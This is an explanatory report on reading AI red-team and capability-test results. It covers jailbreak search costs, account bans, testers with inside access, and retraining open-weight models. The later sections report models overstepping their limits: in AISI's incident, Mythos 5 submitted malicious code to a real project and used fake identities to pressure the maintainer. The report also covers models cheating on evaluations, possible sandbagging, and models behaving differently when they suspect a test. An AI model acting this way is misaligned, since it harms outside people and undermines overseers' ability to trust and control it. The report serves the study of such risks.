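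The expert mostly exploited the weaknesses that the random search had already found. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the two searches ranked the targets almost identically. The random search was therefore a good guide to which safeguards were weak but a poor guide to how easily a skilled person could get past them.

#### FAR.AI's caveats and Google DeepMind's reply

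Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which can be the most effective against strong safeguards. They also ran most models at or near their highest reasoning settings, which generally makes models harder to jailbreak. Both choices made the test easier for the models to pass, but the dollar figures are still based on an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit.

The automatic judge probably made the models look safer too. When people checked 600 of its decisions, they found that it had counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes but had missed 23.6% of real successes. A jailbreak that worked on every request could therefore score about 76%, barely above the 75% threshold. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so if its errors were spread evenly, a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% and fall below the threshold. The errors were evidently uneven,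 because the expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. But the lack of any for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Google DeepMind's director of AGI safety and alignment, Rohin Shah, replied that the results were not "a comprehensive assessment" of how safe and secure Gemini is, because some jailbreaks matter more than others. His point is fair as to what the test measured, since the judge checked that answers were detailed and relevant, but Timm and colleagues did not directly check whether the answers were accurate or would have helped a criminal. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a way to grade the severity of jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the grades would reflect how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works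 and how easy it is to use.

Shah's reply does not explain why Gemini did so much worse than two competitors on the same requests. Some of Gemini's 18 jailbreaks, or of the expert's 231, might matter less because they were less severe, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had none at all.

### What bans change

FAR.AI's cost formula includes model fees but not the cost of lost accounts. For an attacker who needs thousands of tries, bans may cost more than model fees.

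Suppose each try has a 0.0005 chance of success and a 0.005 chance of getting the account banned. Without bans, the attacker would need 2,000 tries on average and would succeed eventually. With bans, the attacker can use an account only until it is banned. Each try is ten times as likely to cause a ban as to succeed, so the chance of succeeding before the account is banned is 0.0005 ÷ (0.0005 + 0.005), or about 9%.

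An attacker with ten independent accounts does much better. All ten fail with probability (10 ÷ 11)<sup>10</sup>, or about 39%, so at least one succeeds about 61% of the time.

| Chance of a ban per try | One account succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds | Accounts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 50% | 99.9% | 1 |
| 0.005 | 9% | 61% | 8 |
| 0.05 | 1% | 9% | 70 |

Bans like these leave each try as likely to work as before, but they force the attacker to keep replacing accounts. In the middle row, the attacker loses ten accounts on average before succeeding. If a new account costs $2, that adds $20 to the cost of the attack. If opening one requires a verified identity document, most attackers will probably give up long before the tenth.

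The accounts must also be independent. If the developer notices that one person owns all ten and closes them together at the first ban, the chance of success falls back to 9%. The developer could lower it further by studying the banned accounts and blocking the prompts they used.

A red team that is exempt from bans can still supply both numbers if the developer counts the bans it would have imposed. One success on the 2,000th try and ten such bans would give the rates in this example. But the estimate would be very rough. A first success on the 2,000th try is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 1 in 79,000 to 1 in 540, so even if the ban rate were known exactly, a single account's chance of success could be anywhere from 0.3% to 27%.

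Attackers can avoid many bans by doing most of their searching on another model. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed prompts on Qwen2.5 0.5B, which anyone can download, and tried them on the larger Qwen3 8B. Within ten tries, the prompts worked on 15% of the requests. Extra computing on the small model stopped helping fairly soon. But if Qwen3 8B had been private, its developer would have seen at most ten suspicious messages per request and none of the work that went into writing them.

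## Reading results from attackers with inside access

Unlike extra attempts, which let an attacker do more of what any customer can do, inside access lets an attacker do things that most customers can't, such as read a filter's scores, study its design, examine the model's weights or retrain the model. No formula corrects for this kind of help. The same access can also be unrealistic for one model and available to everyone for another.

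### Who really has it

AI companies give some testers extensive inside access. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic says it showed filter scores to testers from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as they worked. It also gave them details of the safeguards' design, a record of known vulnerabilities, and versions of the model with different levels of protection, including none. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave AISI similar help, including access to its internal monitoring models.

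Anthropic thinks the documentation helped the testers concentrate on promising areas. The testers found a universal jailbreak that led the company to restructure its safeguards. The help was appropriate for finding weaknesses, but the result does not show how long an outsider would have taken to find the same jailbreak.

| Access | Who has it for a closed model | Who has it for an open-weight model |
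|---|---|---|
| A filter's scores | Staff and chosen testers, and outsiders only if the company uses a filter that anyone can download | Nobody needs them, because whoever runs the model can leave the filter out |
| Knowledge of the defence | Staff, testers and partners, and anyone who reads what the company publishes or what leaks | Anyone can study the defences built into the model |
| The weights | Staff with permission, and thieves | Everyone |
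| Retraining | Staff and thieves, and customers if the company sells a retraining service | Everyone with suitable hardware |

The same test condition can therefore mean different things for two models in a single study. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI compared the hacking ability of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights, with that of closed American models. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the testers disabled safeguards that the public versions of the American models have. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. On the simulated network "The Last Ones", the best American models reached step 28.5 of 32 on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17.

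The comparison of ability is fair, but an ordinary criminal might still get more help from Kimi K3, the weaker model. Anyone with enough computing power could soon run it, while using the American models as they were tested would require stealing them or getting past their safeguards.

### Retraining a model before its release

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers retrained a copy to make it as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who has expertise in machine learning, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers simulated this attacker using OpenAI's best in-house training methods, which few outsiders could match.

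The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. To answer this, Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High. The second was whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, so they also tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

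| Area | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | One point better on one of four main tests and worse on the other three; similar on average in outside tests | Generally the most capable, but often by a small margin |
| Hacking | Lower scores on the puzzles; without hints, neither model could complete any of five simulated networks | Not tested |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either area. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

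A strong attacker failed here, which is the more informative result for setting a bound. Wallace and colleagues also retrained only their own model, gpt-oss, so the other open models in the comparison probably looked weaker than they would have after the same retraining. This exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, which makes the finding that the lead was small more convincing.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. METR (2025), a research nonprofit that reviewed the study's methods, pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The model did only slightly worse than o3, so it had little margin below the High level, and much depended on the fourth test, in which models look for errors in laboratory procedures. When METR asked for clear criteria for the High level, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry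 but did not share them, so outsiders cannot check how close the model came to that level.

METR's review was limited. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers who start from someone else's work, such as a version of the model that a biology company has retrained for legitimate research and published. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it adopted nine of METR's 17. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published review.

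OpenAI's description of the attacker also included skills and a budget but no time horizon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists time horizon among six attributes that developers should specify before they test. The time horizon matters most for open weights, because an attacker with better methods in 2030 will be able to use the same file. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach dangerous levels.

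Anyone could download gpt-oss, so the attacker's access was realistic, and only the attacker's skill and budget were unusual. If OpenAI had planned to keep the model on its own servers, the same experiment would have been a stress test of what might happen if someone stole the weights. Skill and budget may not have mattered much in biology, where most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding a browser. Outsiders could probably do both for far less than the assumed budget.

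### Why weak attackers flatter defences

Some researchers try to give open-weight models safeguards that survive retraining. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had such safeguards, against nine kinds of tampering. They searched through many settings for each attack. They counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a general-knowledge test, since a model that agrees to every request but has lost its knowledge is of little use to a criminal. When they ignored this rule, one model's score fell from 59% to 18%.

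Even with the rule, at least one attack on each model raised the model's harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. These models had at most about 8 billion parameters, but early tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion gave similar results.

Hossain and colleagues then showed how much a defence's apparent strength depends on the attacker. Some of the defences were designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers also ran a version of one attack with less training and little harmful data. The best defence lowered the harmfulness score after this weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every defence in this experiment. A company that sells a retraining service and screens its customers' data might be able to limit them to something like the weaker attack, but it could not limit someone who had downloaded the weights.

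Defences against harmful prompts have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences. Most of the original studies had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used a lot of computing power, the success rate rose above 90% against most of the defences.

Nasr and colleagues criticise two common kinds of test. In one, researchers replay a fixed list of known attacks. In the other, they run a general-purpose search program with little computing power and do not adapt it to the defence. A fixed list cannot distinguish a defence that has only learned to block those attacks from one that would also block new ones, because the attack success rate can be close to zero for both.

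The higher figures are not forecasts either. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could fail, and they did not study how hard it was to break. They still think filters have some value against unsophisticated attackers.

Some of the attacks by Nasr and colleagues also used inside access. One automated attack received confidence scores from the four filters it targeted. But only one filter was proprietary, so attackers could run the other three themselves and read the same scores. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. Collectively, the participants succeeded in every case tested, even with limited information and feedback, so inside access was not essential, at least for a crowd of that size.

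### Removing one privilege at a time

The best way to measure how much a privilege contributed is to rerun the test without it. Nasr and colleagues did this with MELON, a defence that relies partly on the attacker not knowing how it works. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. Knowing the design helped, but MELON usually failed even when the attacker didn't know it.

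Suppose a company tests a filter on a closed model by giving four equally skilled teams the same 100 harmful requests and the same limit on attempts. The first team can see the filter's scores, has full knowledge of the defence and has a promise that nobody will ban its accounts. Each later team has one fewer of these privileges than the team before.

| Team | Requests on which it succeeded | What the result supports |
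|---|---|---|
| All privileges | 92 of 100 | The filter can fail on most of these requests |
| No scores | 88 of 100 | An attacker who knows the defence does not need the scores |
| No scores or knowledge of the defence | 41 of 100 | Skilled outsiders can get past the filter, but less often |
| Ordinary user, who also faces bans | 6 of 100 | Bans stop most of the remaining attacks by a team of this skill |

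The results in every row support the claim that the filter has a weakness. They don't support the claim that outsiders can beat it on most requests, since even the team that was safe from bans succeeded on only 41. An announcement that "attackers defeat the filter 92% of the time" would be true only of the first team. But the company could not call the filter secure, because a skilled outsider with an ordinary account still succeeded on six requests.

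With 100 requests, some of these differences could be due to chance. If the requests are roughly independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of removing the scores runs from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 4. The later fall from 88 to 41 is much too large to be due to chance.

The order in which testers remove the privileges also affects how important each one looks. From these four rows, knowledge of the defence seems to add 47 successes and the scores only four. Suppose a fifth team gets the scores and protection from bans but no knowledge of the defence, and succeeds on 85 requests. Removing only the knowledge then reduces successes by seven, and removing only the scores reduces them by four, but removing both reduces them by 51. Each privilege can largely replace the other, so the company has to protect both. Testing every combination of three privileges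 takes eight runs. A company that cannot do all eight should at least test the full set with each privilege removed separately, and then with all of them removed.

Each run should change only one thing, or the testers will not know what caused a difference in the results. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared a version of Kimi K3 that Moonshot hosted with one that another company hosted. The Moonshot version had a filter and used step-by-step reasoning, while the other had neither. Any difference in their behavior could come from the filter, the reasoning, the hosting or some combination.

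Human testers remember earlier runs. A team that has spent a week watching the filter's scores will still know which approaches looked promising after the company hides the scores. The company therefore needs either a separate team for each level of access or one team that starts as an ordinary user and gains privileges later. With a single team, practice would explain some of the improvement.

### When a finding carries over to ordinary users

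Testers can rerun a test without a privilege in two ways. They can start a new search, as the four teams did, to learn whether someone without the privilege would find an attack. Or they can send the attacks they found with the privilege from an ordinary account, to learn whether those attacks still work without it.

The answers can differ widely. Suppose 80 of the first team's 92 successful prompts still work from an ordinary account. An ordinary user with the team's skill would find a working prompt for only six of the 100 requests, but anyone who obtained the team's prompts would succeed on 80. Both figures are correct, and a single public forum post sharing the prompts could raise the number of requests that ordinary users succeed on from six to 80.

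A finding is most likely to carry over to the public system when the attacker needed inside access only during the search, for example to improve a prompt using a filter's scores. The public system also has to match the tested one, with no filters that were missing from the test, and the prompt has to work before the developer bans the sender.

An attack that needs inside access every time does not carry over in this way. If a team gets dangerous help from a closed model by retraining it, a customer who can only chat with the model cannot repeat the attack. The result may still indicate what a clever prompt could draw out of the model, as the experiments on 65 versions of Llama suggested, but it does not prove that such a prompt exists.

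Some attacks need very little access. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tried three attacks on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its developer's official service (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model had refused every harmful request when they asked directly.

| Control over the model's input | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message only | About 15 minutes | 100% |
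| The user's message and the standing instructions | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Both of these and the start of the model's answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The attack with the least access worked at least as well as the others, so hiding the other two controls would not have protected the model. But these were three different attacks, and all succeeded almost every time, so the results do not show whether the extra access would help against a stronger defence.

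The simplest attack was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. It worked unchanged on the new one. A finding can carry over to later models as well as to other users, so a developer should retest old attacks on each new release.

### When unrealistic access becomes realistic

A privilege that nobody outside the company has today may become common after a leak. In the invented example, the filter's design might get out when an employee changes jobs or a partner's computer is hacked. The result for an outsider who was safe from bans would then be the 88 successes in the second row instead of the 41 in the third. The company would be most likely to meet an outsider who knows the design but still faces bans, and none of the four rows covers that attacker. The company should add a run for each leak it considers plausible.

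The company can recover from some leaks more easily than others. It can change a filter on its own servers but, as CTC Sentinel (2026) explains of open-weight models, it can't recall weights once they are published. Results from attackers who had the weights deserve attention even when theft seems unlikely, because after a theft there may be no time to fix what those attackers found.

A model's abilities can also spread without anyone stealing its weights, because a developer can train another model on its answers, a method called distillation. US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six Chinese companies had used distillation on a large scale to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The new model has different weights from the original, so an attack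 that depends on the original's exact weights may fail against it. But if the developer publishes the new model's weights, anyone can retrain a model that has some of the closed model's abilities.

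## Reading results when the model itself is the attacker

To find out what a model could do as a hacker, testers switch off its safeguards, give it tools and let it attack a simulated network for hours, usually several times. They give it this much help because a low score could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the testers failed to bring it out. With its first scaffold, for example, GPT-4 Turbo showed only a small part of its ability to exploit buffer overflows.

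### How much help is enough

A model that refuses to attack gets the same score as one that can't, so testers remove refusals and filters when they want to measure skill. They also look for good tools and prompts, because users will have far more time than testers to find better ones.

Testers usually set the cap on computing power in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When AISI ran Mythos Preview on its cyber ranges in April 2026, it gave the model a budget of 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit. On "The Last Ones", which would take people around 20 hours, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. It therefore completed about 18 steps on average in the seven failed attempts,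 progress that the 30% success rate doesn't reflect.

A low token cap can also distort trends. AISI estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long human experts need for them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The February estimate came from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget for the ranges. AISI has since found that raising the cap changes how fast the leading models seem to be improving. This may be because newer models make better use of a large budget than older ones do, so tests with a small budget understate the difference between them.

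A time limit has the same effect. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes an assessment led by OpenAI's experts in which GPT-6 Astra needed 29 hours to break into one piece of software. A test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Investigators then discovered that the copy it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so the success overstated what the model could do to the real product. But the model adapted its attack to the public release in another 12 hours.

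Testers can show whether the budget was large enough by publishing the success rate at several budgets. If the rate is still rising at the cap, an attacker with a larger budget will probably do better. If it levels off well before the cap, a larger budget alone may not help, though a better scaffold could.

Extra help also narrows the capability claim. When experts lead a test, for example, readers need to know how often the experts redirected the model. If they did so every hour, the result describes a model working with experts, and a novice might get much less from the model.

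### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) announced the first results from Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range. The range has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones", and its designers did not plant a route for the model to find. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and a design review by security experts.

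| Model | Completed runs in which it solved the range | Median cost of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headlines came from GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, less than a third of the median. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, but Thesis9 points out that this compares building a test with passing it. A fair comparison would need human attackers on the same network.

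If the twelve runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this range is about 74% to 100%. The main uncertainty therefore comes from the test conditions rather than from chance.

| Condition | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | The model could attempt things that the public version may refuse or block |
| Automated controls were running, but no security team was watching | Nobody could notice the attack and cut it off |
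| A configuration mistake gave the models access to some internal systems at the start | The runs did not test whether the models could get in from outside |
| The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users | There were fewer ways in, but also less to search |
| The models had no internet access | They could not look anything up or download tools, which probably made the task harder |
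| The designers planted no route | The models had to discover their own attack |

The result supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, without its cyber safeguards and with some initial access, can plan and complete its own attack on a small network that has good automated defences but no one responding. AISI gave a useful example of how to word such claims in April, when it described Mythos Preview as "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had gained access to the network. "At least" marks the result as a lower bound, and the rest of the sentence specifies the target and the starting point.

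According to Thesis9, AISI thinks the December results support OpenAI's decision to rate the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its safety framework. One of OpenAI's criteria is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The accidental access weakens that argument a little because the models skipped some of the early steps, though they still had no login credentials. AISI plans to run the next version of the range with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

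The results do not show how often the model would succeed if it attacked companies, or whether it could stay hidden from their security teams. A criminal using the public version would also have to bypass its safeguards throughout an attack that takes hours. But OpenAI offers approved security professionals a more permissive version, with monitoring, so a few customers work under conditions closer to those of the test.

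GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret than the successes, because the model might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompts, as AISI acknowledges. Once a model wins every run, the success rate can't show further improvement. Cost still can, as it did between the two Astra models, and so can a set of tasks graded by difficulty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security laboratory Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category, so the suite can still measure better models.

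### When the model cheats

In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model cheats if it reaches the answer without using the skill the testers wanted to measure, for instance by finding a published solution or exploiting a fault in the scoring software.

Cheating can bias a score in either direction, depending on how the testers count it. Suppose a model succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, and the testers later learn that it cheated in 15 of the 60. Counting every success gives a score of 60%, which is too high if the model could not have solved some of the 15 honestly. Counting the 15 as failures gives 45%, which is too low if the model could have solved some of them honestly. Leaving them out gives 45 of 85, or 53%, but this assumes that the model would have done as well in those 15 runs as in the others. The best remedy is to close the shortcut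 and repeat the 15 runs. Until then, the testers should publish the range from 45% to 60% and explain what the model did.

If a range has no planted route, it's harder to say what counts as cheating, because any path through the simulated network could be a genuine attack. The designers also have no intended solution to compare the path with, so they may not notice if they accidentally make the task easier. The extra access in Zero Energy was a mistake of this kind, and it biased the result upward.

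### Ability and tendency

A capability test measures what a model can do. AISI says that finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity is a significantly harder scientific problem. A model could be able to attack a company but never do so unless someone asked. In July 2026, a test of hacking ability unexpectedly produced evidence about whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity.

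AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a challenge, with seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI left internet access on so the models could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, a model took actions against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

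In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour. It has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The conditions clearly contributed. The internet connection gave the model an opportunity, and turning off the filters removed one barrier. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the task had no solution within its intended limits. AISI accepts that its design choices "enabled the behaviour" to some degree. But nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and in some runs it went beyond the task despite having the instructions needed to solve the range as intended.

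A harsh test can be good evidence that a model will sometimes behave in a certain way, as long as the testers did not ask for the behaviour or make it unavoidable. It is much weaker evidence of how often the model will do so elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. That figure needs care even as a rate for this one test, because the nine runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

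Another investigation shows how much the setting matters. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber evaluations in which Claude models might have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to someone else's system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth, found later in a set of records that this search had missed. A subsequent search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. These numbers can't be compared directly with AISI's nine in 43, because AISI counted a broader set of actions and the models and tasks differed. Still, anyone who applied AISI's 21% rate to cyber evaluations in general would have expected thousands of cases.

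Anthropic's four incidents are also weaker evidence that a model would knowingly attack a stranger, because the evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake had made this untrue.

### The replays

Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas" in its reasoning, so it might have mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation at AISI by replaying the incident without an internet connection (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

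During a long task, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue, while another program generated realistic responses to its commands. They ran this continuation 25 times for each number of added facts. Separately, they asked the model whether the task permitted an attack and whether an attack would harm a real person.

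After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. A simple factual mistake does not explain the attacks, because the model gave the right answer when asked.

The replays began when the attack was well under way, so they can show only whether the model would stop, not whether it would have started if it had known the facts from the beginning. The researchers also counted preparing an attack as attacking. A warning in a summary may carry less weight than one in the original instructions, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge. For some other models, the gap between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked after saying that a real person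 would be harmed, but the gap almost disappeared when the researchers compared its actions with its answers about whether the maintainer was real.

The researchers then built 100 new scenarios to see whether the problem was more widespread. Each gave a model a difficult hacking challenge, a summary of failed attempts, and apparent internet access. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often it stated in its reasoning that the responses to its commands were fabricated.

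| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that responses were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

The eight models attacked at widely different rates under the same harsh conditions, so something about the models mattered as well as the conditions.

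A model could score low because it lacks the skill to attack, so a low rate of misbehaviour is reassuring about its tendencies only if it was able to misbehave. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles in its reasoning, while Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 might therefore score higher if attacking were easier. Opus 4.8 also gave practical reasons for not attacking, and it ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs, so its 8% may be too low.

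Small changes in the instructions can have large effects. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the task, and the number of runs with actions against outsiders fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Both figures come from the ten scenarios that had provoked attacks from GPT-6 Astra most often in early testing, so neither is typical even of this test. But because the scenarios were the same with and without the added sentence, the comparison still suggests that clear instructions prevent most of these attacks, though not all.

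GPT-6 Astra also asked for permission in 82% of runs in those ten scenarios. It always received the same automatic reply, an instruction to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. In a workplace, a person might have said no, so the test is harsher than supervised use, but it is quite realistic for a model that a company leaves to work overnight.

### Models that suspect a test

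A test can overstate the danger if the model concludes that its target is simulated and attacks where it would otherwise have held back. The test can also understate the danger, because a model that suspects someone is judging its conduct may behave unusually well.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% may be too high for the first reason, since it usually stated that the responses were fabricated. Souly and colleagues think this may have caused some of its attacks but still find them concerning, partly because the attacks broke the limits of the task even if the target was imaginary. Models can also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that such reasoning appeared in 0.76% of its internal use of a model. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. That seems right for deciding what to investigate,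 but a rate from runs in which the model called the environment fake should not be treated as the rate in ordinary use.

The low attack rates for newer Anthropic models may be too low because the models suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of its conduct, in only 2% of runs, while its successors did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Nobody can yet separate the two explanations using AISI's evidence. The newer models attacked less in these scenarios, but it does not follow that they would attack less when they didn't suspect a test.

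Testers can partly correct for this by reporting the runs without suspicion separately. Suppose a model never attacks in 100 runs but voices suspicion in 80 of them. The other 20 runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the attack rate is below about 14%, whereas 100 runs without suspicion would have lowered that limit to 3%. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 20 runs without writing it down. Mythos 5 identified the exercise as a test of alignment 45% of the time when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, though the question itself may have prompted some of those answers.

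Suspicion can affect capability tests too. A model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, would score lower than it should. Sandbagging could not explain a success such as GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy, because holding back cannot raise a score, but it is another reason to be cautious about a failure.

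## Estimating real-world risk from a stress test

When a red team gets past a model's safeguards, the company learns that someone with the team's advantages could do it. To forecast harm, the company also has to estimate how many people would want to cause the harm and choose this model to help them. It then has to estimate how many of those people would get past the safeguards before the company stops them, receive answers good enough to act on, and finish the steps that the model can't do for them.

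### Multiplying the chain

The simplest forecast multiplies these five links. Suppose a company wants to know how many extortion attacks on small firms its chatbot will help criminals complete next year. The numbers below are invented. The last column shows how the forecast changes when one link varies across its range and the others stay at their middle estimates.

| Link | Middle estimate | Plausible range | Completed attacks a year |
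|---|---|---|---|
| People who seriously try | 1,000 | 100 to 10,000 | 0.05 to 5 |
| Share who choose this model | 20% | 10% to 40% | 0.25 to 1 |
| Share of those who get past the safeguards in time | 10% | 5% to 20% | 0.25 to 1 |
| Share of those who get good enough answers | 50% | 30% to 80% | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Share of those who finish the remaining steps | 5% | 1% to 25% | 0.1 to 2.5 |

Multiplying the middle estimates gives 0.5 attacks per year, or one every two years. The red-team results helped estimate only the share of attackers who get past the safeguards. Uncertainty about that share changes the forecast by a factor of 4, compared with a factor of 100 for uncertainty about how many people will try.

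The five estimates are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. If each range is a 90% interval, the errors are independent, and each true value is as likely to be half its middle estimate as double it, then the combined 90% interval runs from about 0.02 to 10 attacks a year, a factor of about 20 above and below the middle estimate. The number of people who try accounts for 58% of the uncertainty (measured as variance on a logarithmic scale), the share who finish for 28%, and the safeguards for 5%. A red team that measured the safeguards exactly would reduce the factor only from 20 to 19.

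The test was still worth running. If the company had previously thought that anywhere from 1% to 100% of people would get past the safeguards, the factor would have been 42 before the test and half that afterward. Further testing of the same kind would add little.

The interval is also lopsided, so the average of the possible outcomes is about 2.7 attacks a year, five times the middle estimate. Most of the difference comes from a small chance of very many attacks. A company that plans for the average would therefore prepare for far more attacks than one that plans for the middle estimate.

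Multiplying averages can hide the risk from rare skilled attackers, because the people who get past safeguards are often the ones able to complete an attack. Suppose, leaving aside the other links, that 990 of the 1,000 people are casual and ten are skilled. If 5% of the casual people get past the safeguards and 1% of those complete an attack, that group completes about 0.5 attacks. If 90% of the skilled people get past and half of those complete an attack, they complete 4.5, bringing the total to about 5. Multiplying the average rates across all 1,000 people would give only about 0.9.

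The chain also counts attacks that would have happened anyway. In the middle case, ten people reach the last link and 5% of them finish. If 3% would have finished with other tools, the model accounts for 0.2 of the 0.5 attacks. This difference is the uplift, or how much more people achieve with the model than with the other resources available to them.

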